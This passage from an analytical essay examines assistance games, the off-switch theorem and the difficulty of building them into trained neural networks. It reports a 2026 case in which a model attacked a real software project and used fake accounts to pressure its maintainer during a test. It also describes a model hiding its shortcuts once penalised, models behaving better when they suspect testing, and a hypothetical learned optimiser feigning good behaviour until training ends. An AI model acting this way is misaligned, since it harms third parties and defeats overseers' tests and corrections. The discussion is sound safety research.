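Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, also writing in July 2026, drop the requirement that the robot solve the game in advance. Their players repeat a one-step game for $T$ rounds. In each round Harriet sees the current $\theta$ and acts, the robot responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The measure of success is an approximate form of regret:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H,\pi^R)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t,\pi^R_t)$$

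This is 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the players earned. The factor comes from the problem's diminishing returns. A robot policy is a table with one response for each human action, and given the table, Harriet's best action is easy to find. Adding a useful response helps less when the table already has many good ones. Efficient algorithms can guarantee 63 per cent of the maximum for problems of this kind, and here they can guarantee no more unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

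The regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and halving the bound on this average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that Harriet can use to announce a new policy for the robot, the bound on total regret improves to about $T^{1/2}$, and halving the bound on the average takes only about four times as many rounds.

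Sixty-three per cent is a weak guarantee for safety. Suppose Harriet says yes or no to each hotel, and the robot then decides whether to book. To fit the required range, we rescale the hotel's value so that −40 becomes 0 and +60 becomes 1. A robot that follows her answers averages 0.58, one that books everything averages 0.5, and one that books nothing gets 0.4. The guarantee requires only $0.63 \times 0.58$, or 0.37, so a robot that ignores Harriet's answers could meet it. The algorithms may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

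The robot needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. Harriet coordinates by running an algorithm that computes a good pair of policies. She follows her half, changing her policy rarely enough that the robot can adapt. But this robot also learns from its reward every round, so wireheading is possible again.

### Thinking takes time

These algorithms all run outside the game. The robot calculates before the first move or between moves, and the world doesn't change while it does so. An embedded robot's calculations happen within the world and take time, so somebody else may take the last hotel room before the robot finishes.

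Russell and Subramanian took up this problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, long before assistance games existed. They point out that a perfectly rational agent, which takes the best action at every instant, does not exist outside trivial environments, because computing which action to take requires time. AI researchers had often settled for an agent that eventually finds the action that was best when it started computing. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

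An agent could instead decide which calculations are worth doing, but that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original one. Suppose each minute of delay lowers Harriet's payoff by 1. Her payoff is 18 if the hotel robot asks her at once and 15 if it first spends three minutes confirming that it should ask. If it thinks for more than eight minutes before asking, she would have been better off had it booked at once without asking.

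Unfinished calculations also leave the robot uncertain in a way that the game doesn't represent. In the standard game, the robot is unsure only of $\theta$. The rules of the paperclip game imply that Harriet's lower threshold is 44.6¢, but a robot that has completed only the first step of the calculation doesn't know whether it is 44.6¢ or 50¢. More arithmetic would settle this without watching Harriet. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because anyone who is certain of the premises must also be certain of everything they imply.

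Logical uncertainty can strengthen the case for deference. Suppose a robot knows exactly what Harriet wants, and calculates from timetables and price lists that a hotel is worth 30 to her. By the off-switch theorem, this robot has no incentive to ask. But suppose it also knows that one in ten such calculations has the wrong sign, in which case the hotel is worth −30. Booking is then worth $0.9 \times 30 - 0.1 \times 30 = 24$, and waiting for her answer is worth 27, provided that she doesn't make the same mistake. The robot has something to learn from Harriet even though it is certain of her preferences. This requires the robot to know that its calculations can go wrong, which the robots in Carey's example did not.

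### The best program for the machine

Russell responds on pages 187 and 188 of *Human Compatible* by no longer requiring optimal behaviour. There is good reason to think that no physical machine could play Go perfectly in a practical amount of time, and the real world is harder than Go. The theorem he hopes for therefore compares a machine only with others of the same capabilities. Even then, it would hold only with very high probability, because a learning machine can be unlucky. If a roulette ball landed on zero forty times in a row, the machine might reasonably conclude that someone had rigged the table and still be wrong.

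Russell and Subramanian call the underlying standard bounded optimality, and they apply it to programs rather than single actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. This avoids the regress of thinking about how long to think, because the designer compares whole programs, including the time they spend deliberating. A program that always asks Harriet immediately might well do better than one that first calculates the value of asking.

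A proof of this kind requires an exact description of the machine, including how long it takes to run each program, and a model of how the world changes while a program runs. The hard part is showing that no other program would do much better. Russell and Subramanian did this for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also define a weaker standard, modelled on how complexity theory compares algorithms, which should be easier to meet in complicated cases. For games as large as the Minecraft task, designers instead train a neural network, without a proof that no other program would do much better.

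An assistance game adds Harriet to the problem. The score is her reward, so the proof requires a distribution over $\theta$, which the designer could get wrong. It also requires a model of how she would respond to each program, since she might teach a slow robot differently from a fast one. A program that is best if she responds one way could be a poor choice if she responds another way, just as the right code in the paperclip game depended on the code she used.

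The standard does not favour deference either. For the confident robot, whose belief about the hotel's value ranges from −10 to +90, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking. If interpreting Harriet's answer takes computing time worth 1, the best program books without asking. On a weak enough machine, even the best program may understand Harriet badly.

Bounded optimality drops the assumption that the robot can compute an exact optimum without computational limits, but it still separates the robot from its environment. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action. The robot can run out of time, but because its program isn't part of the environment's state, nothing in the environment can slow its processor or rewrite its code.

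## When the robot's policy comes from imperfect training

After arguing that AlphaGo has no clearly defined purpose, Russell describes it more modestly on page 210 of *Human Compatible* as the result of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. The training produced a function that evaluates Go positions, which the program combines with a search through possible moves. The function and the search are both good but not perfect. The statement "AlphaGo's purpose is to win" therefore summarises how people made the program, and can't serve as a premise in a proof about what it will do.

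The same applies to a robot that people have trained to help Harriet. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot maximises its estimate of her reward. Whether a trained robot does this depends on how well the training went, so the assumption has to be checked.

### Two uses of an assistance game

Designers can build an assistance game into the robot's own reasoning. The robot's program then stores a description of the game, keeps a belief about $\theta$, updates that belief when Harriet acts, and works out which action is worth most. The safety proofs describe this kind of robot.

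Designers can also use the game as a training environment. They run it on their own computers to train a neural network, and the finished robot contains only the network. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from a distribution that the designers chose.
2. The network plays the robot. A program that imitates a person, and knows $\theta$, plays Harriet.
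3. The computer, which also knows $\theta$, adds up the reward.
4. After a batch of games, the computer adjusts the network's parameters $w$ so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

Training therefore looks for parameters that make the average score over $N$ sampled games as high as possible:

$$\hat{J}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_{i,t},\,a^H_{i,t},\,a^R_{i,t};\,\theta_i)$$

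This resembles the value $J$ from the definition of the game, but an average over samples replaces the expectation, a model of a person replaces the human's policy, and the designers' distribution replaces the prior. The designers also get the best network that the adjustments happened to reach rather than the maximum.

A robot that reasons with the game has a belief that people can inspect. An engineer could read off that it assigns a 40 per cent chance to Harriet disliking a hotel, and correct the figure if it is wrong. A trained network has many parameters, none of them labelled as a belief. The network may contain something that works like a belief, since that would help it score well, but training doesn't require this.

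The robot in the theorem also defers because of its belief, so if an engineer corrects an overconfident belief, the robot will ask the human. A trained network asks because asking scored well in the sampled games, so it may not ask when a booking ought to make it unsure.

Finally, the theorem applies to any hotel, even one unlike any the robot has seen, as long as the robot's model is right. A high average score on sampled games does not by itself imply anything about how well the robot will do in a game that differs from all of them.

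An explicit belief can be wrong, as it was for the robot that was certain a paperclip is worth at least 25¢. But an engineer has some chance of finding the mistake before the robot acts on it.

### What an average score allows

In the original hotel example, asking Harriet is worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10. A policy that skips the question with probability $p$ is therefore worth $18 - 8p$. It is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum as long as

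$$p \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{8}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.8$, which is less than 5 per cent of the value of asking, the policy may skip the question in one booking out of ten. The more confident robot gains only 0.5 by asking, so a policy within 0.8 of the optimum may never ask.

Suppose that one booking in a thousand is for a conference with a hundred guests, for which every value in the original example is a hundred times as large. Skipping the question about a conference then loses 800 instead of 8. A policy that always asks about ordinary bookings but never about conferences loses $0.001 \times 800 = 0.8$ on average. This is the same loss as before, but it is much harder to detect.

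| | Skips the question for one ordinary booking in ten | Never asks about conferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss per booking | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss each time it skips the question | 8 | 800 |
| Chance that 50 random tests reveal no fault | About 0.5 per cent | About 95 per cent |
| Random tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault | 29 | About 3,000 |

Training can miss conferences for the same reason. A sample of 1,000 bookings has a 37 per cent chance of containing no conferences. If it contains none, the score doesn't depend on how the network handles them, so the network's behaviour on conferences is a by-product of what it learned from ordinary bookings.

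More samples solve this problem if they come from the right distribution. But if the designers trained the robot for families and an events company buys it, one booking in ten might be a conference. The average loss would then be 80 per booking, a hundred times the figure from the tests.

Theorems about learning can leave the same gap. The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove for repeated assistance games limits only the total loss. Besides the 37 per cent that it gives up from the start, it allows a loss of roughly $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, which is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. The players could therefore lose everything in each of a thousand rounds, and those could be the rounds in which Harriet tells the robot to stop.

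### An assistant trained in Minecraft

The Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how well this kind of training can work. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The researchers tested their assistants on houses that had not appeared in training.

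They first tried PPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The standard version produced an assistant that built none of the house. The researchers think the rewards were too noisy, because they depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the plan is often wrong. The clearest signal early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant built almost nothing.

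The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly. In a footnote, they warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Difficulties in training can therefore lead designers to use a different game that lacks the properties for which they chose an assistance game.

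AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from acting on it. A single network takes in the history of the game and predicts the plan, the human's next action, and the reward still to come. It also recommends an action for the assistant. A search procedure similar to AlphaGo's uses these outputs to simulate sequences of actions and choose between them. During training, the network learns to recommend the actions that the search would choose.

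The table shows the results with a simulated human. The PPO figures are for the best version, which also had an extra training signal that encouraged correct blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
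| AssistanceZero with the search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero keeps something like an explicit belief. For each of the 1,100 locations, the network gives a probability for each of the ten block types, so 11,000 numbers approximate a distribution over more than $10^{400}$ houses. These numbers leave out how the blocks are related. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all brick, the network can give each block a probability of one half for each material, but it can't record that the blocks must match.

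The belief also comes from training. It tended to fit the most recently seen houses too closely, so the researchers had to add a penalty for straying from earlier predictions. Under Bayes's rule, the order of independent examples does not affect the final belief.

The last row of the table matters most for deference. When the search is running, it uses the predicted plan to calculate rewards, so the plan helps determine the action. Without the search, the assistant acts directly on the network's recommendation, and an engineer who corrected the predicted plan would not change what the assistant does. Yet the assistant scores just as well this way and uses less computing. Designers therefore have a practical reason to remove the step in which an explicit belief governs the action, and an ordinary performance test wouldn't reveal the loss.

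Training also requires a model of the human, and the researchers compared eight. Two assumed that people pursue the reward efficiently, and these models completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. Models that copied recorded human actions predicted people much better but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best models combined copying with search, and the researchers used one of these to train their final assistant. The recordings came from only 18 sessions with five people, so the assistant's training reflected a narrow range of human behaviour.

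Even so, the final assistant helped real people. After building a house once for practice, each participant built it four more times in random order: alone, with a human expert, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the human expert 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

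Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break other incorrect blocks itself. It had learned to treat a correction as evidence about $\theta$, as the robot in an assistance game is supposed to, without being programmed to do so. But the game has no off switch, and a wrong block loses a single point. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce a helpful assistant that responds to correction in situations like those it trained on, though it provides little evidence about rare situations where ignoring a correction would be very harmful.

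### Right in training, wrong afterwards

A trained policy can fail in a new situation by becoming incompetent, as when a robot can't read a foreign hotel's website. It can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an early demonstration in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this less common.

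The hotel robot could fail the same way. Suppose that in every training game, the hotels Harriet might dislike are also the expensive ones. The rules "ask when the hotel is expensive" and "ask when Harriet might object" then produce the same behaviour and get the same score. The network could learn either rule, depending on details of the network and the training method that the designers may not understand. If it learns the rule about price, it will book a cheap room above a nightclub without asking, even though Harriet might object.

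Uncertainty about $\theta$ doesn't protect against this. In each assistance game, the robot is unsure what Harriet wants and is rewarded for behaviour that takes this uncertainty into account. But the ambiguity between the two rules is about what the training was meant to teach. A robot that had both rules among its hypotheses could notice that they disagree about the room above the nightclub, and ask. Training instead produces a single network, and the designers can't tell from its score whether it will ask.

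### Learned optimisers

A rule about prices is a simple habit, but a more capable network might plan. It would consider several actions, predict their results and choose the one that does best by some internal standard. Such a network is itself an optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as a central problem of subsystem alignment. The designers wrote the score that training uses to select a network, but nobody wrote the standard that the network uses to select its actions. Biological evolution is the usual illustration. It selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who plan for many other ends, including having fewer children.

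A learned optimiser with the wrong standard can be more dangerous than a bad habit, because it searches for situations that would otherwise arise only by chance. Suppose that in training, Harriet sends a thank-you message exactly when she likes the hotel, and that the network's internal standard is the number of thank-you messages. The network will perform perfectly in training. Later it may learn that she also sends thanks for a bad hotel if the booking comes with a gift voucher. Such bookings might originally have been one in a thousand, but a planner that scores higher on them can make them common. The earlier calculation of average loss would then no longer apply, because it assumed that the policy doesn't affect how often the high-loss case comes up.

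Testing may also fail if the network can tell when it is being tested and its standard depends on what happens after training. If it skipped the question during training, the designers would adjust it, and its later behaviour would no longer serve its present standard. It therefore has a reason to ask Harriet every time until training is over. The estimate that 3,000 random tests would probably reveal a fault assumes that the network behaves the same way in tests as in use, and if it doesn't, even a million tests might reveal nothing.

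None of this shows that training usually produces such networks. A network that follows simple habits often scores as well as one that plans, and a network has to be quite capable before it can reason about its own training. The search in AssistanceZero is not an example either. It relies on learned predictions, but the researchers wrote the search and chose what it maximises.

The problem of learned optimisers arises for systems that people train. It would not arise in the same way for a machine that engineers built from parts they understood, with explicit beliefs, an explicit objective and a planner that uses both, because training would not select its objective. Russell mostly seems to have this kind of machine in mind in *Human Compatible*. He expected in 2019 that superhuman AI would require several breakthroughs, and thought that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a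 superintelligent machine that they could only treat as a black box. He advises against methods that guarantee we won't understand the result, such as the simulated evolution of programs.

Training a large neural network has much in common with simulated evolution, since both keep whatever scores well, whether or not anyone knows why. Companies make today's leading AI systems this way, so the theorems about assistance games apply most directly to a kind of machine that most developers aren't building. The distinction isn't absolute, because an assembled machine would probably also contain learned parts, as AlphaGo does. If a learned part became an optimiser, it would raise the same problem within that part.

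### Stated judgement and conduct in current models

In the off-switch theorem, the robot's estimate of an action's value determines whether it acts. Recent evidence from language models suggests that designers can't assume this holds in a trained system, although the experiments don't involve assistance games.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test when it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

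*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

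With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

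Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would resemble goal misgeneralization, with good behaviour carrying over to some kinds of situation but not others. They did not test this explanation, which would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

If the explanation is right, it matters for any robot that comes out of training, whether or not the training used an assistance game. Asking such a robot how sure it is that Harriet would like a hotel only shows how it answers questions. The designers have to watch it make bookings to find out whether it will ask her first. Its answers and its behavior can differ, just as the Minecraft assistant's predicted plan and chosen action can differ when its search is off. In a robot that reasons explicitly with the game,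 the same belief determines both how sure it says it is and whether it asks her.

Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant could have the same file, so by Bayes's rule it should leave the odds unchanged. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for the opposite conclusion. Ordinary mistakes would presumably have gone both ways, so this pattern suggests that the models were partly fitting their reasoning to a course of action already under way. The off-switch theorem assumes that the reasoning comes first. In many other runs, the models attacked without considering possible harm. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the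 runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

These replays are limited as evidence. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Designers would also usually put an instruction not to attack in the original task, where a model might follow it more reliably than in a summary. The models could also sometimes tell that they were in a simulation. The researchers left out one model, GPT-6 Astra, because it recognised the simulation too often. They also think that the better behaviour of a newer model, Opus 5.5, may partly reflect its awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. Even without a hidden long-term goal, a model weakens the test if it behaves better when it suspects that it is being tested.

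Trying to train the gap away by penalising bad reasoning can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly less often but took them without mentioning them more often, so the penalty changed its disclosure more than its behaviour.

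The case concerns written reasoning rather than beliefs about $\theta$, so it bears only indirectly on assistance games. It suggests that designers who penalised a robot for expressing too much confidence might get one that expresses doubt and books the hotel anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by training the predicted plan against the real plan, so a prediction scored well only if it was accurate. They could do this because the real plan was available in their simulator, but with a real Harriet, nobody has the true $\theta$ to compare with the robot's belief.

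### Is near-optimal good enough?

A defender of assistance games can reply that no engineer builds the ideal object described in a proof. The Minecraft assistant was not optimal, but people still built their houses with less work. A policy that is close to the best one and passes thorough tests may be good enough.

This is convincing for mistakes that are common and do little harm. If the robot skips the question for one in ten ordinary bookings, Harriet will soon get annoyed and complain, and the designers can retrain it.

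The reply also works for some rare but serious mistakes, if the designers can anticipate them. They can make conferences half of all training games instead of one in a thousand. A policy that never asks about conferences would then lose an average of 400 in reward per game. A policy within 0.8 of the optimum on this new mixture could skip the question for at most one conference in 500, whereas before it could skip the question for all of them. The limit for ordinary bookings loosens from one in ten to one in five. Getting within the same 0.8 may also be harder when the rewards are much larger.

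A better standard would require the policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every situation, not just on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the robot could then skip the question for at most one conference in a thousand, however rare conferences were. But designers can't test every situation, and learning theorems of the kind described above don't provide this guarantee. Russell remarks that in engineering generally, a test doesn't prove that the same system will work in other circumstances.

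The defender can also argue that the game is still a useful target because the right things count as mistakes in it, including fooling Harriet into approving a bad hotel. The warning about the altered Minecraft reward is a good example. The researchers had defined the game they were trying to solve, so they could see that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks departed from it, and what the danger was.

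For language-model assistants such as chatbots, someone would first have to turn the target into a score. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version in which the actions are messages and $\theta$ is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user and is given the description, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would still give it a low score.

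The assistant would, however, gain by fooling the judge. The researchers claim only that it would have less incentive to deceive, and this seems right, since a judge that knows the task is harder to fool than a user who sees only the result. But the training would reward whatever the judge accepts, which can differ from what a user who wrote that description would have wanted. For programming tasks, the researchers suggest replacing the judge's opinion with a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed, as long as the hidden tests covered them.
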